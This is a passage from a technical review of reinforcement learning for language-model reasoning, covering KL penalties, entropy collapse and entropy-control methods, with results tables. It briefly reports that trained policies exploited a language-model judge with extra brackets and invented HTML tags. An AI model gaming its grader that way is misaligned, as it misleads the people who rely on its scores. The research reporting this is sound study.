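- **$k_3$ in the reward:** partial or complete collapse at every $\beta$ tested.

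With $\beta=0.05$, the Qwen model trained with $k_1$ in the reward scored 6% higher on mathematics and 19% higher on college science, in relative terms, than the one trained with $k_3$ in the loss. For Llama, the gains were 16% and 4%. Some of these gains may come from a difference in penalty strength, because the same $\beta$ can produce a stronger penalty with $k_3$ in the loss, as in the two-action example, and models trained with weaker penalties generally scored higher in these experiments.

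The best KL estimator can also depend on the type of model. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) studied models that generate text by repeatedly refining it, and found that $k_2$ was the most stable estimator and $k_3$ was unstable.

### Why reasoning researchers dropped it

The original case for the penalty was that reward models are accurate only near the text they were trained on. A program that compares a final answer with the correct one doesn't have this weakness. Its reward is also limited to 0 or 1, which rules out the failure that Kwa and colleagues described.

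The penalty also becomes large in long responses. If the policy differs from the reference model by an average of 0.01 nats per token, the total over 10,000 tokens is 100 nats. With $\beta=0.01$ and the penalty in the reward, this subtracts one point, as much as a correct answer adds. A model that is learning to write much longer solutions, or to check its work, has to move at least this far from the reference model. Without the penalty, there is also no need to run a reference model.

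By 2025 the developers of DAPO, GLM-4.5 and Olmo had dropped the penalty, while the Kimi team kept it for stability. Ackermann and colleagues compared the options on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. In some runs a rule-based program checked the answers and their format, and in others a small language model that knew the correct answer gave a score from 1 to 5.

| Source of the reward | Policy size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
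|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 0.5 billion | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rule-based checker | 1.5 billion | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Language-model judge | 0.5 billion | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Language-model judge | 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The penalty was useless or harmful with the checker, but with the judge, the larger model's accuracy collapsed without it, even though the judge was given the right answer. Policies learned to exploit the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. The argument for dropping the penalty therefore depends on having a checker that the policy can't exploit, which many tasks outside mathematics and programming lack.

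Ackermann and colleagues propose gradient regularization, which penalises large gradients instead of distance from the reference model. They argue that a policy exploiting a flaw in the reward often sits on a sharp peak, where small changes to the policy would lower its score a lot. The method did best in all four comparisons, but the models were small, and the researchers ran the larger one only once per setting.

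Training can make a model worse at some problems even when the checker is accurate. On the MATH competition problems, an unregularized model's accuracy on the easiest questions kept rising between steps 250 and 1,000, from 87.0% to 87.9%, but its accuracy on the hardest fell from 15.2% to 14.3%.

### The case for keeping it

One reason to keep the penalty is to protect abilities that the reward doesn't test, but the evidence that it does so is mixed. InstructGPT lost some abilities even with a very strong penalty. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, strengthening the penalty by raising $\beta$ lowered scores on college physics, chemistry and biology as well as on mathematics.

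There is better evidence that the penalty helps keep training stable. Large training runs often generate responses and update the policy at the same time, so the responses come from an older version of the policy. Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles with responses that were up to 5, 10 or 20 updates old. A small penalty ($\beta=0.005$) kept training stable in cases where it was unstable without one, provided the penalty used the $k_1$ estimator in the reward or the $k_3$ estimator in the loss.

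In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning*, Cao, Bai and colleagues (2025) apply a KL penalty only to tokens where the policy is already nearly certain. They aim to keep alternatives available at those tokens while leaving the others free to change.

NVIDIA's work on prolonged reinforcement learning (ProRL) combines a very small penalty with a reference model that changes during training. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter model with $\beta=0.0001$ on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic and instruction following. The researchers argue that groups who dropped the penalty had mostly started from base models, which need to change a lot. NVIDIA's model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's examples to write coherent reasoning, so large changes could do more harm.

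Over time the penalty can outweigh the reward and stop the policy from improving. When scores stalled or fell, the NVIDIA team replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the policy and restarted the optimiser. By the end of the first run, training was unstable and scores were falling, but after a reset the same settings produced further gains. Across all the runs, accuracy rose by 14.7 percentage points in mathematics and 13.9 in programming, though these gains came from the full training method, including changes to clipping and the choice of problems.

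According to the formula for the best policy, each reset multiplies the probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ again if training reaches the optimum. Two rounds at $\beta=1$ therefore give the same result as one round at $\beta=0.5$, and ten rounds give the same result as one round at $\beta=0.1$. Resetting after every update would turn the penalty into a kind of trust region.

In practice, resets can do more than weaken the penalty. When Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts, resets raised a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%, and no fixed $\beta$ they tried matched that. They attribute the difference to long training between resets, which moves the policy to flatter regions where the reward model is more accurate. But resets did not help a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, one of the four tested on summaries, and they did worse than a fixed penalty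 for two of the three model sizes on the instruction-following task.

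## Why entropy collapses in reasoning training, 2025

The KL penalty had also served as an entropy bonus, so groups that dropped it often had no other term in the objective to keep the policy's choices varied. In many of their runs, entropy fell almost to zero early in training. Accuracy rose quickly as entropy fell, and then both levelled off.

### Cui and colleagues' law

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, measured entropy and accuracy during training in 11 open models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. They trained the models on mathematics and programming problems without a KL penalty or entropy bonus. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. By step 800, a third of the way through training, the figures were 94%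 and 93%.

One curve fitted the relationship in all their runs:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

In the equation $R = b - ae^H$, $R is accuracy on test problems, $H$ is the average entropy per token, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the model and the training data. At zero entropy $e^H$ equals 1, so accuracy can't exceed $b - a$. Suppose a model scores 20% when its entropy is 0.5 nats and 40% when it has fallen to 0.1. Solving for the constants gives $a = 0.37$ and $b = 0.81$, so reducing entropy from 0.1 nats to zero would raise accuracy by only 4 more points, to the ceiling of 44%.

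For the Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 training steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with a typical error of 0.9 points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming. On the 7-billion-parameter model, GRPO, RLOO and PRIME (which also learns rewards for intermediate tokens) all followed the same curve. This suggests that the choice of algorithm affects how fast a run moves along the curve more than it affects the curve itself.

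The good fit is weaker evidence for a ceiling than it looks. At low entropy, $e^H$ is close to $1 + H$, so the law is nearly a straight line. Any two quantities that change quickly and flatten together would fit it fairly well. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) derives the same formula approximately, but only for an exponentially shrinking learning rate and a fully trained model that earns the maximum reward. Cui and colleagues caution that the law may not be universal, since groups using other starting models, or responses not sampled from the current policy, saw different entropy patterns.

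### Which updates lower entropy

A language model gives every token a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, $\pi(a) = e^{z_a}/\sum_b e^{z_b}$. Raising one logit takes probability from every other token. Differentiating the entropy with respect to a single logit gives

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_a} = -\pi(a)\,\big[\ln \pi(a) + H\big]$$

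Since $-H$ is the average of $\ln\pi$, the bracket measures how far this token's log-probability lies above the average. Adding up the effects of small changes to all the logits gives a covariance:

$$\Delta H \approx -\sum_a \pi(a)\big[\ln\pi(a)+H\big]\Delta z_a = -\mathrm{Cov}\big(\ln \pi(a),\, \Delta z_a\big)$$

Under the natural policy gradient, each logit changes by the learning rate $\eta$ times the token's advantage, so the change in entropy is $\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(\ln\pi, A)$. Under the plain policy gradient, each logit changes by $\eta\,\pi(a)A(a)$, which is larger for likelier tokens with the same advantage. Cui and colleagues adapted the natural-gradient result from a 2025 post by Jiacai Liu and derived the plain-gradient result. In both cases, entropy falls when likelier tokens also have higher advantages.

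Take three tokens with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, which have an entropy of 0.80 nats. The table shows the effect of changing one logit by 0.5:

| Token | Change in its logit | New probabilities | New entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (0.7) | +0.5 | 0.79, 0.14, 0.07 | 0.64 |
| First (0.7) | −0.5 | 0.59, 0.28, 0.14 | 0.94 |
| Third (0.1) | +0.5 | 0.66, 0.19, 0.15 | 0.88 |
| Third (0.1) | −0.5 | 0.73, 0.21, 0.06 | 0.73 |

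For small changes, the threshold is a probability of $e^{-H}$, here 0.45. Rewarding a token above this threshold lowers the policy's entropy, and rewarding one below it raises the entropy. Penalizing a token has the opposite effect. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) derived the same four cases for updates to a single sampled token and confirmed the direction of each in training runs.

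Entropy falls on average because a pretrained model's most likely token is usually a good one. If only the first token leads to a correct answer, the advantages are 0.3, −0.7 and −0.7, and entropy falls both when the first token is reinforced and when either of the others is penalised. If only the third token is right, entropy rises at first, then falls once that token has become likely. Some of the collapse is therefore a result of learning, since a policy that has learned the single right choice has low entropy in either case.

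Some of the entropy lost in reasoning training doesn't need to be lost to increase reward. Suppose two tokens with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 both lead to correct answers, and a third, with probability 0.1, doesn't. The two good tokens have the same advantage, 0.1, but the plain policy gradient raises the first one's logit twice as fast. The policy therefore favors the first token over the second more and more, although both are equally good.

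### How well the covariance predicts real training

Cui and colleagues tested the formula on Qwen2.5-7B, treating each whole response as one action and updating once per batch. The covariance stayed positive throughout, and its curve closely resembled the rate at which entropy fell. The covariance was larger on easy problems, where the model's confidence better predicts correctness.

A few tokens accounted for much of the effect. At the first training step, the average covariance per token was 0.003, while the top 0.02% of tokens averaged 5.65. The top 0.2% contributed about twice the net total, and the rest offset the excess.

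Later tests disagree about how accurate the formula is. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found only weak rank correlations between the covariance and the change in entropy from step to step. It suggests that the optimiser is responsible, because the derivation assumes plain gradient descent, which real training runs don't use. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared saved checkpoints instead of single steps. Its version of the covariance approximation predicted the direction of the entropy change in 42 of 44 cases, with a median error of 12.7% in the size. Comparing checkpoints probably averages out much of the noise in single updates, which would explain most of the disagreement. The formula therefore seems more reliable for describing the trend than for predicting the next step.

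### Why fresh data doesn't prevent the collapse

The derivation above treats each logit as a separate adjustable number. In a real network, all the logits depend on the same weights, so making "thus" more likely may also make "therefore" more likely. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, proved a version that allows for this. For a small update with step size $\alpha$ in state $s$,

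$$\Delta H(s) \approx -\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{a,a'}\big[A(s,a)\;L(s,a')\;u(s,a)^{\top}u(s,a')\big]$$

The tokens $a$ and $a'$ are independent samples from the policy, $L$ is a token's log-probability minus the average, and $u = \nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta$ is the direction in the weights that makes a token more likely. The product $u^\top u'$ measures how much making $a$ more likely also makes $a'$ more likely. To first order, entropy changes by $\alpha$ times the dot product of the reward's gradient and the entropy's gradient, and writing out both gradients gives the formula. If different tokens don't affect each other and the directions have similar lengths, the formula reduces to an average of advantage times centred log-probability times probability, which is close to Cui and colleagues' result. The theorem leaves out the effect of updates made in other states, which share the same weights.

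The formula doesn't depend on old data, clipping or repeated passes over a batch, so even a strictly on-policy method, which updates once and then discards its responses, loses entropy whenever the model already favors the responses that earn higher rewards. Reusing a batch makes entropy fall further. In Apple's experiments with Qwen3 models, those trained with GRPO lost nearly 90% of their entropy, while those trained with on-policy RLOO lost considerably less.

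In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found almost no benefit from fresh data. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, using either eight updates per batch or one. In both cases, entropy started at about 0.25 nats, dropped sharply within 50 steps and soon approached zero. Tokens whose updates lowered entropy consistently outweighed those whose updates raised it. The two research groups used different models and tasks. Xu and colleagues also gave the single-update methods a learning rate 2.8 times as high in their main experiments, which may have cancelled some of the advantage of updating less often.

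The collapse comes partly from implementation details around the policy gradient, such as clipping. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) analyses training with random rewards, which give the policy nothing to learn. It proves that, under certain conditions, PPO's upper clipping limit still lowers entropy, while the lower limit raises it.

Rounding can tilt this balance, because many training programs store log-probabilities in BF16, a 16-bit number format with few digits of precision. Petrenko and colleagues proved that this rounding makes probability ratios slightly too large on average, so tokens hit the upper limit too early and the lower limit too late. When they fixed the rounding and trained in a more precise 16-bit format, entropy under DAPO rose in a task where it had collapsed. They conclude that some of the collapse other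 groups reported may have been a numerical artefact.

### A robot starts out random, a language model starts out nearly decided

An untrained robot policy samples its torques from wide bell curves, usually with one width per joint, and it can improve without those widths shrinking. The widths can hold steady because the covariance in the formula is zero while reward rises steadily in one direction. A torque slightly above the centre and one equally far below it are then equally likely but have opposite advantages. This symmetry is usually missing when a model chooses from a list of tokens.

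A language model also starts reinforcement learning with much less entropy. A policy that chose evenly among 50,000 tokens would have 10.8 nats per token, but Xu and colleagues' model began with about 0.25 because pretraining had already settled most of its choices.

The remaining entropy is concentrated in a minority of tokens. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-8B write more than a million tokens of solutions to competition problems. About half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01 nats, and only 20% had more than 0.672. The tokens with the highest entropy, which Wang and colleagues call forking tokens, tended to be words such as "wait", "however", "since" and "suppose", where the reasoning can take a new direction. Those with the lowest entropy tended to be word endings, fragments of code and parts of mathematical expressions.

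They tested the idea by changing the sampling temperature, which flattens the token probabilities when high and sharpens them when low. Lowering it at the forks hurt accuracy much more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it elsewhere could produce nonsense, while a moderate rise at the forks improved accuracy. A fall in average entropy to near zero therefore matters more than the small starting figure suggests, because the model mostly loses its ability to try a different approach.

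Wang and colleagues then trained Qwen3 models with DAPO, using gradients from only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch:

| Model | AIME 2024, all tokens | AIME 2024, top 20% | AIME 2025, all tokens | AIME 2025, top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights | 33.3% | 34.6% | 25.4% | 26.3% |
| 14 billion weights | 45.2% | 50.4% | 38.1% | 42.9% |
| 32 billion weights | 55.8% | 63.5% | 45.6% | 56.7% |

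Training on only the other 80% of tokens made the 8-billion-parameter model much worse. Most tokens can be expected to contribute little, because a choice the model has already settled produces almost no gradient. The improvement in the larger models is harder to explain. Wang and colleagues suggest better exploration, since entropy stayed higher when training used only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. However, each AIME has only 30 problems, and the trained models also wrote longer solutions.

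Training changed few of the forks, the positions where the model is most uncertain about the next token. After 1,360 steps, 87% of the positions in the 14-billion-parameter model's top 20% by entropy were also in the original model's top 20%. The most uncertain positions tended to gain entropy in that run, which used DAPO's raised upper clipping limit, so entropy collapse isn't inevitable.

### Does training only narrow what the base model could already do?

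Average accuracy can rise while the range of problems a model can solve shrinks. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 2%, and training changes these figures to 90% and 0%. Average accuracy on a single attempt, pass@1, rises from 16% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both and the trained model solves only A, so pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

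Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that trained models did better with one attempt at mathematics, programming and image-based problems, but their base models overtook them as attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-weight base model was ahead by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In one of their own runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.

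With so many attempts at a numerical answer, a model could get it right by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved. On school word problems, they found at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 problems the base model had solved and 23 of the 25 the trained model had solved. On AIME, the figures were 5 of 6 for the base model and 4 of 6 for the trained model. The results were the same in programming, where a lucky guess would have to pass every test.

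They also found that the base model gave high probability to the solutions the trained model wrote, and that it could solve nearly all the AIME 2024 problems the trained model could. They concluded that reinforcement learning made the model better at finding solutions it could already produce, without adding new ones. PPO, GRPO, RLOO and three other algorithms gave similar results. By contrast, a model that learned from DeepSeek-R1's written solutions outperformed its base model no matter how many attempts both were given.

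The replies mostly accept the measurements and dispute how far they generalise:

- *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that the answer depends on the length of training. Early on, the policy concentrates on what already works and may narrow, while prolonged training can explore and expand.
- *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems. Some that the base model failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but a larger number stopped being solvable as training went on, so the total hid the gains. Training only on problems from the group with no success in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.
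- *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts that standard training stays within the base model's range. A problem with no correct response gives the policy nothing to reinforce, and those are the problems at the edge of its ability. It proposes ordering the training problems to get past this.

There is strong evidence that some problems drop out, but the results for individual problems contradict the stronger claim that reinforcement learning can't add anything. "Unsolvable" here also means only that correct solutions are rare. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so training may have raised a tiny probability instead of creating a new ability. The practical benefit is the same for someone who can make only a few attempts.

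### Whether low entropy causes the plateau

Low entropy could stop a policy from improving, or it could just mean the policy has learned what it can from its training problems. Cui and colleagues' law is consistent with both explanations.

One mathematical argument for a causal role uses a result by Shen, cited by Chen and colleagues, that the size of the policy gradient is at most twice the entropy. For a choice between a right token and a wrong one, the gradient is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the right token. It is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and about 0.01 at both $p = 0.99$ and $p = 0.01$, so a confidently wrong policy gets as weak a signal as a confidently right one. At $p = 0.01$, a group of eight samples would also include the right token only 8% of the time. The bound doesn't prove a causal role, because the Adam optimiser rescales small gradients, so they don't necessarily produce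 small steps.

Petrenko and colleagues offer more direct evidence from AppWorld, a benchmark in which a model completes everyday tasks by operating simulated apps. Across several algorithms, test accuracy increased with the total entropy a policy accumulated over training. Policies that collapsed early did worse, while policies whose entropy differed only in the final steps scored about the same. This is compatible with Cui and colleagues' law, because accuracy rises within a run as entropy falls, but runs that lose entropy more slowly can end up higher. The correlation overstates the effect somewhat, since accumulated entropy and accuracy both tend to grow with the length of a run. It was also weaker on AIME, perhaps because Qwen3's developers had already trained it heavily on similar problems.

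Their best test was to train a policy on one task and then on another. Policies that had first trained on AIME with GRPO, and so had little entropy left, learned AppWorld much less well than policies that had trained with DAPO or with a method designed to hold entropy steady. The same happened with the tasks in the opposite order, and each result is an average of three runs. Using a new task rules out the explanation that there was little left to learn, which could account for a plateau on the first task. This is good evidence that entropy collapse makes later learning harder, though GRPO may have changed the policies in other ways too.

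Restoring entropy doesn't reliably restore performance, however. When Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Raising the temperature evens out the token probabilities at each step but doesn't change their ranking, so it can't undo the changes training made to that ranking. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning on language models, describes a run whose entropy stayed up while its accuracy fluctuated. Cui and colleagues held entropy at different levels during training and saw no relationship between the level and the final accuracy.

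## Keeping entropy up, 2025–2026

PPO already included an entropy bonus to keep a policy from converging too early. The bonus adds the policy's entropy, multiplied by a coefficient $\beta$, to the training objective. It had worked on Atari with $\beta = 0.01$, so researchers tried it when entropy collapsed in reasoning training. It worked poorly there, so they developed several replacements, most of which change how strongly an update affects particular tokens.

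### Why one coefficient rarely suits 100,000 tokens

Suppose one action is right and earns 1 more in reward than any of the others. The policy that maximises average reward plus $\beta$ times entropy gives each action a probability proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, which is the earlier result for the KL penalty with a reference model that treats all actions equally. With $N$ actions, the right one gets

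$$\pi(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1+(N-1)\,e^{-1/\beta}}$$

An Atari game has at most 18 joystick actions, while a language model may have 100,000 tokens:

| $\beta$ | Right action, 18 actions | Right action, 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100% | 99.98% |
| 0.08 | 99.99% | 73% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 18% |
| 0.2 | 90% | 0.15% |

Quadrupling the entropy coefficient does little harm when a policy has 18 actions to choose from, but with 100,000 tokens it turns a policy that is almost always right into one that is almost always wrong.

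The threshold also depends on the reward difference, because only the ratio of that difference to $\beta$ matters. A single token in a long solution usually changes the chance of a correct answer by much less than 1. If a token changes it by 0.1, the 18% in the table applies at $\beta = 0.01$, the usual Atari value.

Much of the added entropy also comes from useless tokens. If a model is 99% sure of one token and gives the other 1% to a sensible alternative, its entropy is 0.056 nats. Spreading that 1% evenly over 100,000 tokens gives 0.171 nats, so the entropy bonus is three times as large even though almost all of those tokens are nonsense. This is a bigger problem in long responses. With a 0.1% chance of a nonsense token at each step, a 5,000-token solution has more than a 99% chance of containing at least one. Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, similarly attributes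 the problem to the huge number of possible responses and the rarity of good ones.

### Experiments with the bonus

Xu and colleagues added an entropy bonus with a fixed coefficient of 0.01 to GRPO. After about 400 steps, entropy grew out of control and responses became much longer. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was still 2.3 points above plain GRPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. But they tested the best checkpoint from each run, chosen on those same benchmarks, so the score doesn't reflect the later growth in entropy. More exploration should help a model solve more problems when it gets many attempts, but with 32 attempts per problem on AIME 2024, the model solved 50.1%, compared with 59.8% for plain GRPO.

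In Chen and colleagues' tests, the bonus did worse than plain GRPO in 8 of 12 comparisons. Cao and colleagues also saw entropy explode.

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a series of runs in which a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model learned to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. Without entropy control, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps and learning stalled. Two separate runs used an entropy bonus. A large coefficient made entropy explode and the output incoherent, and a smaller one didn't hold entropy steady either. Verma argues that a constant bonus can't balance a downward pressure that changes during training. Two coefficients on one task don't prove this, but the argument fits the calculation above.

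One improvement is to adjust the coefficient during training. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) found that results were very sensitive to a preset coefficient and to the training data. Its method sets a target entropy and adjusts the coefficient to keep entropy from falling below that target. Petrenko and colleagues tested a similar controller, which doubles the coefficient when entropy is below its starting value and halves it when entropy is above. This raised GRPO's scores on AppWorld, the benchmark of everyday app tasks, by 2 to 5 points. A uniform bonus can therefore help if its coefficient is adjusted continually, but it uses a lot of memory because it requires scores for every token in the vocabulary at every position.

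Other researchers limit the bonus to plausible tokens. Shen's method, AEnt, measures entropy over a smaller set of tokens, after rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1, and adjusts the bonus's coefficient automatically. Shen reports that it consistently beat the baselines on mathematics. SIREN, the method in *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), measures entropy over only the most likely tokens and applies the bonus only at high-entropy positions. It also aims to keep entropy near its initial level instead of maximising it. Under either method, spreading 1% of the probability over the whole vocabulary would add almost nothing to the bonus.

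### DAPO's higher upper limit

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, began with a GRPO run on Qwen2.5-32B that scored 30% on AIME 2024, compared with 47% for DeepSeek's run on the same model. Entropy fell quickly in the initial GRPO run, and responses to the same question were often nearly identical.

DAPO attributes the fall in entropy to PPO's upper clipping limit, which restricts unlikely tokens much more than likely ones. In its runs, the tokens that hit this limit had an average probability below 0.2.

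Their remedy, called Clip-Higher, sets the two limits separately:

$$\mathrm{clip}(r,\;1-\epsilon_{\text{low}},\;1+\epsilon_{\text{high}}),\qquad \epsilon_{\text{low}}=0.2,\quad \epsilon_{\text{high}}=0.28$$

A token with a probability of 0.01 can now rise to 0.0128 in one batch instead of 0.012. This small difference compounds over many batches. A good token that reached its limit in every batch would rise from 0.001 to 0.5 in 26 batches instead of 35. The team left the lower limit unchanged because loosening it would let training push unlikely tokens towards zero.

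Xu and colleagues found that updates to tokens at the upper limit tended to raise entropy, while those at the lower limit tended to reduce it. A higher upper limit therefore lets through more of the updates that raise entropy.

DAPO includes several other changes, and the team added them one at a time:

| Version | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30 |
| + ignore responses cut off at the length limit | 36 |
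| + Clip-Higher | 38 |
| + gradual penalty for responses near the length limit | 41 |
| + equal weight for every token | 42 |
| + replace questions with all answers right or all wrong | 50 |

Clip-Higher added only 2 points, while the last change added 8. The order in which the changes were added probably affects these gains, since removing the higher limit from VAPO lowered its score by 14 points. Other groups have mostly had good results with Clip-Higher. It beat plain GRPO in all 12 of Chen and colleagues' comparisons, by an average of 2.2 points on one model and 1.1 on the other, and *Scaling Up RL* reports that it helped retain entropy in much longer training. In Verma's runs, it delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it. Clip-Higher has no effect when the policy updates only once per batch, because every ratio is then 1.

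### Clip-Cov and KL-Cov

Cui and colleagues, who derived the link between entropy and covariance, used it to choose which tokens to restrain. Each sampled token $i$ gets a score

$$c_i = \big(\ln\pi_i - \overline{\ln\pi}\big)\big(A_i - \bar A\big)$$

where the bars are averages over the batch. Clip-Cov picks a few high-scoring tokens at random and leaves them out of the gradient. KL-Cov keeps them in but adds a KL penalty. Verma used Clip-Cov on 0.02% of tokens, with scores between 1 and 5. In a batch of 256 responses with 3,000 tokens each, that is only about 154 tokens.

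Clip-Cov often spares unlikely tokens in wrong answers from being pushed down further, although Verma describes the tokens it spares as ones on which the policy is becoming overconfident. In Xu and colleagues' runs, the average log-probability started at about −0.25, and each question had eight responses. A token the policy is certain of is then only 0.25 above the average. The largest advantage GRPO can give with eight responses is 2.65, so the token's score can't exceed 0.66. A token with a probability of 0.01 is 4.36 below the average, and in a wrong answer with an advantage of −1 it scores 4.36. At that entropy, the tokens Clip-Cov spares must mostly be unlikely ones in wrong answers.

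The results are inconsistent. In Xu and colleagues' tests, both methods beat GRPO by 5 points or more on average. In Chen and colleagues' tests, Clip-Cov gained less than 2 points on the same 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and lost 0.7 points on a general model. It also lowered the mathematics model's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 37.2% to 27.4%.

Verma's final run combined Clip-Cov with the higher upper limit. Entropy oscillated and then drifted slowly from 0.73 to 0.64, without collapsing or exploding. The accuracy gains are less certain, because the run's best score on the TriviaQA question set, 66.7%, came from about 36 questions, and two later tests with 500 questions gave 55.6% and 44.0%.

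### REPO and ADAPO

Petrenko and colleagues proposed changing the advantage itself. Their method, regulated entropy policy optimization (REPO), subtracts a multiple of the token's centred log-probability:

$$A_{\text{REPO}} = A - \beta\,\big(\ln\pi - \mathbb{E}[\ln\pi]\big)$$

With the same $\beta$ for every token in a given state, REPO's expected gradient is provably identical to that of an entropy bonus. Unlike the bonus, REPO needs only the probability of the sampled token, so it takes no extra memory.

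The version they tested, REPO-R, makes $\beta$ proportional to the size of the advantage. In their code, which drops the centring for speed, this becomes

$$A_{\text{REPO-R}} = \begin{cases} A\,(1-\zeta\ln\pi) & \text{if } A>0\\ A\,(1+\zeta\ln\pi) & \text{if } A<0\end{cases}$$

In REPO-R with $\zeta = 0.05$, a token with a probability of 0.01 counts 1.23 times as much in a right answer and 0.77 times as much in a wrong one. For a token with a probability of 0.9, the factors are 1.005 and 0.995. Unlike an ordinary entropy bonus, REPO-R never rewards a nonsense token just for being unlikely. A controller doubles $\zeta$ when entropy is below its starting value and halves it when entropy is above, and can make $\zeta$ negative if entropy stays too high.

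Adaptive DAPO (ADAPO) adjusts the upper clipping parameter, $\epsilon_{\text{high}}$, to keep entropy near its initial level. It starts with DAPO's value of 0.28, multiplies it by 1.05 when entropy is below the initial level and by 0.95 when entropy is above it, and keeps $\epsilon_{\text{high}}$ between 0.2 and 0.32.

The table shows the percentage of AppWorld tasks completed, averaged over three runs, on the normal and challenge test sets:

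| Method | 8B, normal | 8B, challenge | 32B, normal | 32B, challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 46 | 21 | 67 | 46 |
| GRPO with adaptive entropy bonus | 48 | 26 | 71 | 49 |
| REPO-R (based on GRPO) | 49 | 25 | 73 | 54 |
| DAPO | 51 | 28 | 73 | 52 |
| ADAPO | 53 | 30 | 78 | 58 |
| RLOO, one update per batch | 53 | 32 | 77 | 61 |

REPO-R beat GRPO by 3 to 8 points, and ADAPO beat DAPO by 2 to 6. REPO-R's advantage over the adaptive bonus is less convincing. It scored 1, 2 and 5 points higher in three columns but 1 point lower on the 8B challenge set, and standard deviations between runs reach 6 points. Much of the benefit may come from the controller. RLOO, which has no entropy control, did about as well as ADAPO.

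### Balancing the updates

Xu and colleagues designed a method for policies that update once per batch, where changing the clipping limits can't help. On-policy entropy flow optimization (OPEFO) first estimates how each sampled token's update will change entropy:

$$\Delta H_t \approx -\eta\,A_t\,(1-\pi_t)^2\,(\ln\pi_t + H_t)$$

It then adds up the increases, $U$, and the sizes of the decreases, $D$. It multiplies the updates that raise entropy by $1+\lambda$ and those that lower it by $1-\lambda$, where

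$$\lambda = \frac{D-U}{D+U}$$

If $D$ is 6 and $U$ is 4, then $\lambda$ is 0.2 and both totals become 4.8. The method needs no target entropy or hand-set coefficient.

The next table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks and the share of AIME 2024 problems the larger model solved within 32 attempts. The smaller model's averages for Clip-Cov and KL-Cov are calculated from its six individual scores and differ from the printed averages of 48.9 and 49.2.

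| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen3-4B | AIME 2024, 32 attempts (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, eight updates per batch | 45.5 | 44.8 | 59.8 |
| Entropy bonus | 47.8 | 48.0 | 50.1 |
| Clip-Higher | 49.8 | 49.1 | 57.7 |
| Clip-Cov | 50.7 | 50.3 | 59.0 |
| KL-Cov | 50.5 | 50.3 | 60.1 |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 50.1 | 50.1 | 61.3 |
| OPEFO, one update per batch | 52.4 | 51.9 | 62.4 |

OPEFO beat its baseline, GRPO with one update per batch, by 2.3 and 1.8 points. Switching from eight updates per batch to one gained about 5 points without OPEFO, though the learning rate also changed.

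It isn't clear why OPEFO works as well as it does. Xu and colleagues report that $\lambda$ averaged about 0.001 over training, which changes a typical update by a tenth of a percent. Fixing $\lambda$ at that value gave a score of 49.8 on the 7-billion-weight model, slightly below the baseline.

### Rounding and the entropy bound

Petrenko and colleagues traced the BF16 rounding that lowers entropy to a default setting in common training software. The software computes the probability ratio from two rounded log-probabilities, so

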